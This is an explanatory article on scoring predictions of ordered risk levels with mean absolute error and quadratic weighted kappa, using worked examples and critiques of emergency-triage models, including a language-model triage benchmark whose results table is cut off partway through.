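# Mean absolute error and quadratic weighted kappa as measures of risk-level predictions

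## Ordered risk levels and how predictions of them are scored

Mean absolute error (MAE) and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) are statistics for judging predictions on an ordered scale, and both penalise a prediction more heavily the further it is from the correct category. They matter for safety because many systems sort cases by risk. Emergency departments rank patients by urgency, classifiers rate online posts for signs of suicide risk, and content filters grade text by how harmful it is. The main figure reported for such a system is usually accuracy, the share of cases it puts in exactly the right category. Accuracy treats all errors as equal, so rating a critical patient as high-risk lowers it by the same amount as rating that patient as low-risk.

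Risk levels are a small number of categories ordered from least to most dangerous. A critical case is more dangerous than a high-risk case, but the scale does not specify how much more, or whether the step from high to critical is as large as the step from low to moderate. Statisticians call such data ordinal.

To score a system, an evaluator needs a reference label for each case, which is the level treated as correct. An expert usually assigns it. When several experts rate the same case, they often disagree, and the evaluator has to settle on one level. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025), a study of injury to the vocal folds, took the most common clinical rating as correct, and also computed a version of each measure that gave more weight to images with more agreement among the clinicians. An "error" is therefore a difference from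 expert judgement, which may itself be wrong.

### The confusion matrix and an example

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each reference level received each predicted level. Here the rows are reference levels and the columns are predictions, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Take an invented set of 100 cases, of which 40 are truly low risk, 30 moderate, 20 high and 10 critical. Classifier A produces this table:

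| Reference level | Predicted low | Predicted moderate | Predicted high | Predicted critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Moderate | 3 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 34 | 21 | 10 | 100 |

Classifier B produces this one:

| Reference level | Predicted low | Predicted moderate | Predicted high | Predicted critical | Total |
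|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Moderate | 3 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Critical | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 37 | 26 | 19 | 18 | 100 |

The moderate and high rows are the same in both tables, so the classifiers differ only in their errors on low and critical cases. A predicts moderate for eight low cases and high for two critical cases. B predicts critical for those eight low cases and low for those two critical cases. B therefore makes ten distant errors, which are errors of two or more levels, and A makes none.

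In each table, the right-hand column gives the total for each level in the reference labels, and the bottom row gives the total for each level in the predictions. Dividing these totals by the number of cases gives the base rates, which are the shares of cases at each level.

### Accuracy, recall, precision and F1

Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of cases with reference level $i$ and predicted level $j$, $N$ for the number of cases and $K$ for the number of levels. Then

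$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} n_{ii}.$$

Both classifiers put 80 of the 100 cases in the right place, so both have an accuracy of 0.80.

Recall and precision break this figure down by level. The recall of a level is the share of cases truly at that level that the system puts there. The precision of a level is the share of cases the system puts there that truly belong there:

$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{precision}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ji}}.$$

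Recall is 0.8 at every level for both classifiers. It shows that two of the ten critical cases were missed, but not which levels they were assigned to. Precision does differ between the classifiers. A's critical predictions are right 8 times in 10, while B's are right 8 times in 18 (0.44), because B also labels eight low-risk cases critical. But B has better precision at moderate (0.92 against 0.71) and high (0.84 against 0.76), because A puts its eight misplaced low cases in moderate and its two misplaced critical cases in high, while B puts its misplaced low cases in critical and its misplaced critical cases in low.

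These gains and losses nearly cancel in macro F1. The F1 score of a level is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro F1 is the plain average over levels:

$$F1_i = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}_i \cdot \text{recall}_i}{\text{precision}_i + \text{recall}_i}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i F1_i.$$

A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.77. Someone who saw only these two numbers would take the classifiers for near equals.

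"Macro" means that every level has equal weight, so ten critical cases count as much as forty low ones. This is usually desirable when the dangerous level is rare. The alternative is to pool all the counts first and compute a single ratio. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) restates a theorem that, for measures such as precision, the pooled figure equals the average of the per-level figures weighted by their denominators. Pooled precision therefore gives more weight to the levels that the system predicts most often. In this example, it is 0.80 for both classifiers, the same as their accuracy, while macro-averaged precision is 0.80 for A and 0.77 for B.

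None of these measures uses the order of the levels. If the levels were reordered so that critical sat between low and moderate, every figure so far would stay the same.

### Within-one accuracy and mean absolute error

To account for their order, we number the levels from 1 (low) to $K$ (critical, here 4). Case $k$ has reference level $y_k$ and predicted level $\hat{y}_k$. The simplest measure that uses distance is within-one accuracy, the share of cases with $|\hat{y}_k - y_k| \le 1$. It is 1.00 for A and 0.90 for B. *MetaPersona* (2026), which evaluates simulated survey respondents on five-point questions, reports it alongside MAE and QWK. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) describes the general form, in which the permitted margin can be any number of levels. A high within-one accuracy is easier to reach on a short scale. In this example,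 a program that picked one of the four levels at random, with equal chances, would be within one level of the reference for 62.5% of the cases.

MAE is the average number of levels between prediction and reference label:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_k - y_k|.$$

Classifier A makes twenty errors of one level each, so its MAE is 20/100 = 0.20. Classifier B makes ten errors of one level and ten of three levels, so its MAE is (10 + 30)/100 = 0.40. MAE is easy to interpret because it is measured in levels, but its size depends on the scale. An MAE of 0.40 is a larger share of the range with four levels than with ten. For this reason, *MetaPersona* advises comparing the size of its measures only within a task.

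The distance between two levels is the number of boundaries between them, so on a scale of four levels MAE is the sum of three error rates, one for each boundary. Each rate is the share of cases predicted to be on the wrong side of that boundary. For A, 11 cases fall on the wrong side of the boundary between low and moderate, 5 between moderate and high, and 4 between high and critical, for a total of 20. For B the counts are 13, 15 and 12, for a total of 40. Separating the errors this way is useful where people act on a threshold. If a hospital calls a senior doctor for every case at high or above, the middle count is the relevant one, and B makes three times as many of those errors as A.

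MAE ignores the direction of an error. Calling a low case critical is over-estimation and calling a critical case low is under-estimation, but MAE counts each as an error of three levels, whatever the practical consequences. Some evaluators also report the signed bias, the average of $\hat{y}_k - y_k$. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) and *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), two studies of AI marking of student work, both do this. The bias is +0.06 for A and +0.18 for B, so both tend slightly towards over-estimation. Bias cannot replace MAE because errors in opposite directions cancel, so a classifier with large errors in both directions can have a bias of zero.

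MAE is also an average over cases, and common levels dominate it. Macro-averaged MAE corrects for this by computing MAE separately for each reference level and then averaging with equal weight:

$$\text{macro-averaged MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k:\, y_k = i} |\hat{y}_k - i|,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of cases truly at level $i$. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* gives the usual reason for it, that data sets with ordered levels are often unbalanced. For classifiers A and B the correction happens to change nothing. B has an MAE of 0.60 on low and critical cases and 0.20 on moderate and high ones, and since low and critical together make up half the cases and half the levels, both averages come to 0.40. But consider a third classifier that gets all 90 of the less serious cases right and calls all ten critical cases low. Its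 plain MAE is 0.30, better than B's. Its macro-averaged MAE is 0.75, and its recall of the critical level is zero.

### Quadratic weighted kappa, step by step

Unlike MAE, QWK squares the distances and compares the result with what chance would produce. The calculation has four steps.

It starts with a table of weights, one for each cell of the confusion matrix:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}.$$

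With four levels, the weight is 0 for a correct prediction, 1/9 for an error of one level, 4/9 for an error of two levels and 1 for an error of three levels. Dividing by 9 only scales the largest weight to 1. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) note in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves kappa unchanged, so the plain squared distance $(i-j)^2$ can be used instead, which makes the arithmetic easier to read.

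Next comes the observed table, the confusion matrix itself. Multiply each count by its squared distance, add up and divide by the number of cases:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}(i-j)^2.$$

This is the mean squared distance between prediction and reference. Vaughn and Justice (2015) point out in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* that the sum is an ordinary sum of squared errors, which is hard to see in the usual definition by tables. The mean is 20 × 1 / 100 = 0.20 for A and (10 × 1 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 1.00 for B.

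The third step is the expected table. It keeps both sets of base rates and removes any connection between them, as if someone had shuffled the predictions and dealt them out again at random among the cases. The expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by $N$. For classifier A:

| Reference level | Predicted low | Predicted moderate | Predicted high | Predicted critical |
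|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.0 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 10.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| High | 7.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Critical | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

"Chance" here means guessing each level as often as the system actually predicts it, rather than treating all levels as equally likely. A system that rarely predicts critical therefore rarely predicts it in the expected table too. The mean squared distance in this table, $D_e$, is 1.96. For B, it is 2.28.

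The last step is the ratio:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

QWK is 1 − 0.20/1.96, or 0.90, for A and 1 − 1.00/2.28, or 0.56, for B. A value of 1 means every prediction is correct. Zero means the squared distances are as large as shuffled predictions would give, and a negative value means they are larger. If all predictions and reference labels are at the same level, $D_e$ is zero and QWK is undefined.

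Numbering only the levels that occur in a sample, rather than all the levels on the scale, can change the result without anyone noticing. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* numbers the distinct marks in its sample in order, whereas *MetaPersona* keeps the original codes over the full range. If no case or prediction in a sample fell at the high level, critical would be one step from moderate under the first method, instead of two under the original codes.

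### What the expected distance consists of

The expected table looks like a separate ingredient for each pair of levels, but its mean squared distance depends on very little. Let $r$ be the number of a level drawn at random from the reference labels and $p$ the number of a level drawn independently from the predictions. Call their means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_p$ and their variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$. Expanding the square gives

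$$D_e = E(r-p)^2 = E(r^2) - 2E(rp) + E(p^2).$$

Because the two draws are independent, $E(rp) = \mu_r\mu_p$. And the mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so $E(r^2) = \sigma_r^2 + \mu_r^2$, and likewise for $p$. Put these in and collect the means:

$$D_e = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_r - \mu_p)^2.$$

The expected squared distance is the sum of the two variances and the squared difference of the means. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, proves a more general form and traces the argument to a 1973 paper by Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen. In the example, the reference labels have mean 2.00 and variance 1.00. A's predictions have mean 2.06 and variance 0.9564, so the expected squared distance is 1.00 + 0.9564 + 0.06² = 1.96, as before. B's predictions have mean 2.18 and variance 1.2476, so it is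 1.00 + 1.2476 + 0.18² = 2.28.

The observed distance has the same three parts less twice the covariance $\sigma_{rp}$, the term that measures how far predictions and reference labels rise and fall together across the actual cases. Subtracting one from the other leaves a compact formula:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\sigma_{rp}}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_r - \mu_p)^2}.$$

de Raadt and colleagues give it with a factor of $N/(N-1)$ before the squared difference, because they use variances that divide by $N-1$; the value is the same. The covariance is 0.88 for A and 0.64 for B, and doubling and dividing returns 0.90 and 0.56.

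This form shows how QWK relates to the Pearson correlation, which is $\sigma_{rp}/(\sigma_r\sigma_p)$. A constant shift in the predictions doesn't change the correlation, but it can change QWK. If a classifier on a longer scale put every case exactly one level too high, and the reference levels had a variance of 1, its correlation with the reference labels would be 1, but its QWK would be 2/(1 + 1 + 1), about 0.67.

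QWK also depends on the variance of the predictions, which is in its denominator, so it is more than a rescaled squared error. If two classifiers have the same mean squared distance on the same cases, the one whose predictions spread more widely gets the higher QWK. Vaughn and Justice found that, for a simple linear model whose predictions need not be whole numbers, the predictions that maximise QWK are the ones that minimise squared error, stretched away from the mean by a factor of one over the best attainable kappa. This stretch, which is 1.25 if the best kappa is 0.8, gives the predictions the same spread as the reference labels. The variance of the reference labels is also in the denominator, so QWK depends on the base rates of the cases and can differ between two places where a system makes the same kinds of error.

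### Linear and squared penalties

An error of three levels counts as much as three one-level errors under MAE, and as much as nine under squared distance. B's ten three-level errors account for 30 of the 40 levels in its total absolute error and 90 of the 100 units in its total squared distance. B's MAE is twice A's, and its mean squared distance is five times A's.

The right ratio depends on how the predictions are used. A hospital that could tolerate any number of one-level errors but no distant ones might want a steeper penalty than the square, while a hospital whose staff recheck every case might want a flatter one. Squaring also means that a few extreme errors can largely determine the score, which is useful when the goal is to detect such errors but misleading when they come from mistyped reference labels.

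Squaring and chance correction are separate choices, since kappa can be computed with or without squared distances. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* defines three versions of kappa. Unweighted kappa gives every error a weight of 1, linear weighted kappa uses the distance $|i-j|$, and QWK uses the square of that distance. Linear weighted kappa is thus the chance-corrected counterpart of MAE. The full results for the example are as follows.

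| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall of critical | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision of critical | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Within-one accuracy | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MAE | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| QWK | 0.90 | 0.56 |

As the penalty for distance grows steeper, from unweighted to linear to quadratic kappa, A's value climbs from 0.72 to 0.90 and B's falls from 0.72 to 0.56. (To three decimals, B is slightly ahead on unweighted kappa, 0.721 against 0.717, because its predictions would hit the right level by chance a little less often.) De Raadt and colleagues observe that in many real data sets linear kappa is higher than unweighted kappa, and quadratic kappa is higher than linear. In their example, two observers rated a teacher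 on 35 items and disagreed only between neighbouring categories, and the three kappas are 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77. A series that falls, as B's does, is a warning sign of distant errors and can be computed from the confusion matrix alone.

Linear weighted kappa, like MAE, can be broken down by the boundaries between levels. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) shows that it is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas for the two-by-two tables made by splitting the scale at each boundary in turn. In one example, two pathologists graded 118 slides of the cervix on five levels, from negative to invasive carcinoma. The linear weighted kappa is 0.65, and the kappas for the four boundaries are 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest is for the boundary between carcinoma in situ and carcinoma that has begun to invade the tissue. One pathologist put about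 24% of the slides on the invasive side of that boundary, and the other put 8.5% there. A patient would arguably care most about this boundary, but the single figure of 0.65 does not show that agreement is lowest there.

### From disagreement between raters to errors of prediction

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two raters, such as two psychiatrists diagnosing the same patients, agree beyond chance. That version treated all disagreements alike. In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) generalised it so that each pair of ratings could have its own weight, depending on how serious the disagreement was.

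Cohen's weights did not have to reflect the distance between categories, or even their order. The full title of his paper refers to nominal scales, whose categories have no ranking. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives an example with three categories and 200 hypothetical cases. A disagreement between categories 1 and 2 earns no credit, while one between categories 1 and 3 earns a credit of 0.44. Kappa is 0.51 with these weights and 0.43 without weights. Cohen also allowed the two mirror-image cells of a table to have different weights. He thought this made the statistic suitable as a measure of validity, where one set of ratings serves as the standard, as when a classifier is compared with reference labels. QWK gives mirror-image cells the same weight, so exchanging the rows and columns of a confusion matrix does not change its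 value.

Squared weights are widely accepted largely because of the 1973 paper by Fleiss and Cohen, *The Equivalence of Weighted Kappa and the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, which showed that, for large samples, kappa with squared weights is an intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the raters or from noise. A's value of 0.90 therefore means, roughly, that nine tenths of the variance in its predictions and the reference labels taken together comes from differences between the cases. Cohen had already found in 1968 that kappa with squared weights equals the Pearson correlation when both raters use each category equally often. Warrens reports in the 2014 paper that choosing the weights had been a practical problem from the start, and that since the 1973 result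 researchers have used the quadratic version most on ordinal scales.

Machine learning later adopted QWK, along with the verbal grades for its values. Vaughn and Justice mention three contests on the platform Kaggle that ranked entrants by QWK, two on scoring students' written answers and one on detecting diabetic eye disease. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), on the automatic scoring of essays, follows a common convention of calling values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement, from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and from 0.8 upward almost perfect. By that convention, B's agreement with the reference labels is moderate and A's is almost perfect. But A still gets one in five cases wrong and rates two of ten critical cases too low, and "almost perfect" doesn't suit that performance in an emergency department. The same paper lists weaknesses of QWK, including its sensitivity to the distribution of scores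 and a fixed quadratic penalty that may not match what the levels mean.

### The assumption of equal spacing

MAE and QWK both use the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so treat the levels as equally spaced, although the scale's spacing is unknown by definition. The squaring in QWK makes a two-level error count four times as much as a one-level error, but every one-level error still counts the same, wherever it falls on the scale. Vaughn and Justice acknowledge this objection for ratings by people, noting that the difference between essays marked 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between essays marked 4 and 5, but then set it aside. De Raadt and colleagues cite methodologists who go further and advise against using linear and quadratic kappa, because the choice of weights is so hard to justify.

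An evaluator can easily test how much the choice of numbers matters by using different ones. For example, scoring the levels 1, 2, 3 and 6 places critical much further from high than high is from moderate. With these scores, A's MAE rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and B's from 0.40 to 0.64, while QWK falls from 0.90 to 0.88 for A and from 0.56 to 0.49 for B. A still does better than B on both measures, as expected, because B makes ten distant errors and A makes none.

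Changing the spacing between levels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers with similar MAEs. Suppose one classifier makes ten errors in 100 cases, all between low and moderate, and another makes eight, all between high and critical. With equal spacing, their MAEs are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second classifier scores better. If critical is coded as 6 instead of 4, the second classifier's MAE rises to 0.24 while the first's stays at 0.10.

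## Emergency triage in Korea compared with a constant guess

Emergency departments in South Korea sort patients on the five-level Korean Triage and Acuity Scale. Level 1 is for patients who need resuscitation, such as those in cardiac arrest, and level 5 is for minor ailments that can wait two hours. Lower numbers mean greater danger, the reverse of the example in the previous section. The direction does not affect MAE or QWK, which depend only on the distance between levels, but here a prediction whose number is too high is an under-triage.

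In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (2026), Song, Kim and colleagues trained two models to predict these levels. Their data cover 133,198 visits to one university hospital from 2022 to 2024. The models used only what staff can record within moments of arrival: age, sex, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and a pain score, plus two quantities calculated from blood pressure and heart rate. The inputs did not include the reason for the visit. The researchers used 70% of the visits for training and the rest, about 40,000, for testing. They treated repeat visits as separate cases, so the same patient could appear in both sets.

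The reference label was the level that a triage nurse or emergency physician gave on arrival, which can be wrong. For *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (2019), Moon, Shim and colleagues had three experts determine the true level for 1,267 Korean records to study the nurses' mistakes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their models will have learned any errors in the labels.

One model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees and takes the answer that most of them give. The other was XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by those before it. The first two columns below give their published results, except for the distant errors, which are calculated from within-one accuracy. The third gives the scores a program would get by answering "level 3" for every patient, calculated from the number of patients at each level.

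| Measure | XGBoost | Random forest | Always level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 61.0% | 52.2% |
| Within-one accuracy | 94.7% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Distant errors | 5.3% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| MAE | 0.386 | 0.494 | 0.584 |
| QWK | 0.476 | 0.434 | 0 |
| Under-triage | not given | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| Over-triage | not given | 17.4% | 34.7% |

### How the constant guess gets its scores

From level 1 to level 5, the shares of patients are 2.8%, 10.4%, 52.2%, 26.9% and 7.8%. A program that always predicts level 3 is right for 52.2% of patients, one level off for the 37.2% at levels 2 and 4, and two levels off for the 10.6% at levels 1 and 5. Its MAE is therefore 0.372 + 2 × 0.106, or 0.584. These figures use the mix of levels in the whole data set, and the mix in the test sample of 40,000 visits is probably very close to it.

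No other constant answer does better than level 3 on accuracy, within-one accuracy or MAE. But a program that always gives this answer uses no information about the patient and never identifies anyone at level 1, 2, 4 or 5. Of the measures in the table, only QWK shows this. Because the predictions are all the same, shuffling them changes nothing, so the observed squared distance equals the expected one and QWK is exactly zero. Macro F1 would also show the problem, since the program's F1 is 0.69 at level 3 and zero at the other four levels, for an average of 0.14.

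The under-triage rate is the most misleading row because it counts a missed cardiac arrest the same as an urgent case moved down one level. The constant guess looks safer on this measure, under-triaging 13.1% of patients against the random forest's 21.7%, but its 13.1% consists of every patient at levels 1 and 2. Since those levels contain only 13.1% of patients, at least 8.6 of the forest's 21.7 percentage points must come from patients whom the staff put at level 3 or 4.

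### Within-one accuracy of more than 90%

Song and colleagues write that XGBoost "rarely made catastrophic errors", citing its within-one accuracy of 94.7%, and use the same measure to describe the forest's agreement with expert triage as substantial. Both readings are too generous, since guessing the same level for every patient scores 89.4%. Compared with that constant guess, the forest makes about a fifth fewer errors of more than one level, and XGBoost makes half as many. The improvement is real, especially for XGBoost, but describing a score as "above 90%" doesn't show how large it is.

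The researchers add that most of the forest's errors fall between neighbouring levels. This is true of about 78% of them, but it is also true of about 78% of the constant guess's errors. When half the patients are at the middle level and another third are next to it, most errors will be small for almost any system that favours the middle. (The French triage study in the next section had the opposite pattern, with mostly distant errors.)

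The study also offers the reassurance that the forest hardly ever rated a level 1 patient as level 5. But level 1 patients make up only 2.8% of the test visits, or about 1,100, so any particular mistake with them will be rare as a share of all visits. The relevant figure is the share of level 1 patients who received each prediction. The study shows this for the forest in a shaded chart of its confusion matrix, but its text gives no recall for any level and reports only that the forest did best at level 3.

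The published averages do allow an estimate of how many errors were very large. MAE can be written as a sum of shares:

$$\text{MAE} = P(d \ge 1) + P(d \ge 2) + P(d \ge 3) + P(d \ge 4),$$

where $d$ is the number of levels between prediction and reference label. An error of three levels appears in three of these shares, so it contributes three. For the forest, the first share is 39.0% (all errors) and the second is 8.4% (distant errors). Together they make 0.474, and the MAE is 0.494, so the last two shares must add up to about 0.020. Between 1% and 2% of the forest's predictions were therefore three or four levels off, which is 400 to 800 of the test visits. The same calculation for XGBoost gives between 0.35% and 0.7%. These errors include patients at level 1 rated as level 4 or 5 and patients at level 2 rated as level 5, along with the same mistakes in the other direction. The averages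 don't reveal how many of each there were. The constant guess makes no errors of this size, because nobody is more than two levels from the middle.

Song and colleagues also write that the forest's agreement equals or partly exceeds that of skilled nurses, but the source they cite, Wong and Wong (2026), *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, doesn't support this. Two senior nurses in that study independently graded 236 visits in Hong Kong, and their QWK was 0.887, about twice the forest's 0.434. The Hong Kong sample had extra patients from the rare levels, which tends to raise QWK, but the forest's errors would have given only about 0.64 with the same spread of levels. Elsewhere, Song and colleagues mention kappas of 0.4 to 0.6 for manual triage. The forest would fall within that range, but they don't specify which version of kappa it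 refers to.

### The choice of the random forest

XGBoost scored better on every measure the study reports for both models, but Song and colleagues describe its advantage as slight and chose the forest as their main model. They argue that clinicians can understand the forest more easily and that its estimates of which inputs matter are more stable.

XGBoost's advantage over the forest is large when both are compared with the constant guess. XGBoost's accuracy is 15.2 percentage points above that baseline, and the forest's is 8.8 points above. XGBoost's MAE is 34% below the baseline's, and the forest's is 15% below. Choosing the forest gives up roughly half of XGBoost's improvement over the baseline, or about 2,560 correct answers in the test set.

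The two models are closer on QWK, the study's primary measure, with 0.476 for XGBoost and 0.434 for the forest. QWK is one minus the ratio of the mean squared distance to the distance expected by chance, and the chance distance is larger for the forest. The shares that add up to MAE also give the mean squared distance when they are weighted by 1, 3, 5 and 7 (an error of three levels then contributes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The result is about 0.52 for XGBoost, 0.75 for the forest and 0.80 for the constant guess, so by squared error the forest barely improves on answering "level 3" every time. Dividing each model's distance by one minus its QWK gives a chance distance of about 1.0 for XGBoost and 1.3 for the forest. The variance of the reference labels contributes 0.73 to both. Almost all of the rest of the forest's chance distance is the variance of its predictions, about 0.6, compared with at most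 0.28 for XGBoost. The forest uses the outer levels more, which raises its chance distance and partly offsets its larger errors in QWK.

A wider spread is not necessarily a fault, because a model that places most patients near level 3 will have a good MAE but will tend to miss the few at level 1. The forest may find more of those patients than XGBoost does, which would be a better argument for it than the one the researchers give. They publish a confusion matrix only for the forest, so readers cannot check this.

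The researchers' own argument, about interpretability, is weak. A nurse cannot read a forest of many trees at the bedside, so the researchers explain it with two additional techniques. One shuffles the values of an input and measures how far QWK falls, and the other varies an input and plots the effect on the predictions. Both need only a model's predictions, so they would work equally well with XGBoost. The explanations also need checking. The plots show the probability of level 1 or 2 rising sharply with pain, but in the study's table of patients the median pain score is 0 at levels 1 and 2 but 4 at level 3. Both findings can be true, since the plots hold the other inputs fixed, but a clinician would want to know why they differ.

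### Macro-averaged MAE as a remedy

The constant guess does well on MAE because over half the patients are at level 3. *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression* (Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2009) proposed macro-averaged MAE to deal with this kind of imbalance. It computes the MAE separately for each reference level and then averages the results. A program that always answers "level 3" has MAEs of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on the five levels, so its macro-averaged MAE is 1.2.

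This score is the same whatever the base rates. The paper shows that, with equally spaced levels, the middle of the scale is always the best constant answer, and that its macro-averaged MAE on a scale of $K$ levels is

$$\frac{K^2-1}{4K} \text{ for odd } K, \qquad \frac{K}{4} \text{ for even } K.$$

Macro-averaged MAE therefore has a fixed baseline. On any five-level scale, a system has to score below 1.2 to beat a constant guess. With plain MAE, the value to beat varies between datasets, and in the Korean data it is 0.584.

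Baccianella and colleagues tested macro-averaged MAE on 15,763 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, of which 45% had five stars and only 3.9% had one. They trained a standard regression model to predict the stars from the text and compared it with the best constant answer on each measure. For the overall rating, the model's plain MAE was 0.621 and the constant's was 0.631, so by that measure the model seemed to have learned almost nothing. Its macro-averaged MAE was 0.788, well below the constant's 1.2. For the separate rating of value for money, the model had a higher plain MAE than the constant (0.847 against 0.756) but a lower macro-averaged MAE (1.085 against 1.200). The ratings of rooms and service followed the same pattern. The model had learned something about the rarer ratings but made more errors on the common ones.

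The paper also warns against tuning a system on a measure vulnerable to imbalance. Picking the settings with the lowest plain MAE may produce a system that behaves much like the constant guess.

In the Korean data, macro-averaging would give each level 1 patient as much weight as 19 patients at level 3. That suits a task in which the rare patients are the ones in danger, but level 5 patients are also rare and would count about seven times as much as those at level 3. The weights depend on how rare a level is, not how dangerous it is. Placing a dying patient at level 3 is penalized nearly three times as heavily as placing a patient with a minor ailment there, but only because level 1 has fewer patients than level 5. Both errors are two levels off, so the penalties would be equal if the two levels were equally common. An evaluator who wants the penalty to reflect the danger needs to set it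 explicitly for each type of error, as the section on hospital falls discusses. Reporting the MAE for the level where it is largest, alongside the average, helps a little. *How to adapt the performance metrics to ordinal classification by intervals?* (Binotto and Delgado, 2023) describes a variant that uses this largest MAE instead of the mean. The constant guess scores 2 on it because it is two levels off for every patient at levels 1 and 5.

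Song and colleagues don't report macro-averaged MAE, and nobody can work it out from their overall figures.

### A constant guess among the published results

A second Korean study from 2026 did include the baseline. In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) used records from a children's emergency department with the same five-level scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, with rewards that penalised under-triage more than over-triage. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original model, XGBoost and "always level 3" on 14,832 visits.

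| Measure | Always level 3 | Language model before training | Language model after training | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 35.0% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Within-one accuracy | 93.0% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Macro F1 | 0.124 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.618 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.229 | 0.535 | 0.651 |

The trained language model has the highest within-one accuracy, and the constant guess scores higher than the untrained model on that measure. XGBoost scores highest on both QWK and macro F1, and the constant guess scores lowest.

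The results for each level explain much of the disagreement over which model ranks first. XGBoost correctly classifies 52% of the children at level 1 and 62% of those at level 2, compared with 38% and 28% for the trained language model. At level 5, XGBoost correctly classifies 57% and the language model under 4%. The language model puts most of the level 5 children at level 4, which still counts as correct under within-one accuracy.

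Lee and colleagues' main safety measure was the share of visits in which a child at level 1 or 2 received level 4 or 5. This share was 0.65% for the trained language model and 0.96% for XGBoost, and they describe the language model's errors as more safety-oriented. But the constant guess would have a rate of 0%, since it never assigns level 4 or 5. Its overall under-triage rate would also be lower, at 11.3% compared with 14.8% for the language model and 16.1% for XGBoost. A low rate of severe under-triage is therefore good evidence of safety only if recall at the dangerous levels is also high. Lee and colleagues recognise this, and conclude from the 38% recall at level 1 that the model is unsuitable for identifying the sickest children on its own.

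### Eleven language models on a conversational benchmark

A triage nurse has to ask questions before choosing a level. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) introduces EHR2Dial-Triage, a benchmark that simulates these conversations using MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency department records. One language model plays the clinician and another plays the patient, who may disclose only facts that the record supports. In the risk-level task, eleven models read the same finished conversations and predict the patient's recorded level on the Emergency Severity Index, which also runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

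Zhu and colleagues report macro F1, QWK and the under-triage rate for 1,013 test visits. The last row of the table below is again calculated from the base rates, assuming that the test visits have a similar mix of levels to the full set of 4,041 visits. The full set was designed to include many urgent cases, and its shares from level 1 to level 5 are 16.7%, 30.8%, 42.3%, 9.9% and 0.3%.

| Model | Macro F1 | QWK | Under-triage |
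|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.321 | 0.517 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.293 | 0.411 | 46.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.253 | 0.404 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.277 | 0.400 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.297 | 0.367 | 44.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.221 | 0.321 | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.243 | 0.298 | 33.7% |
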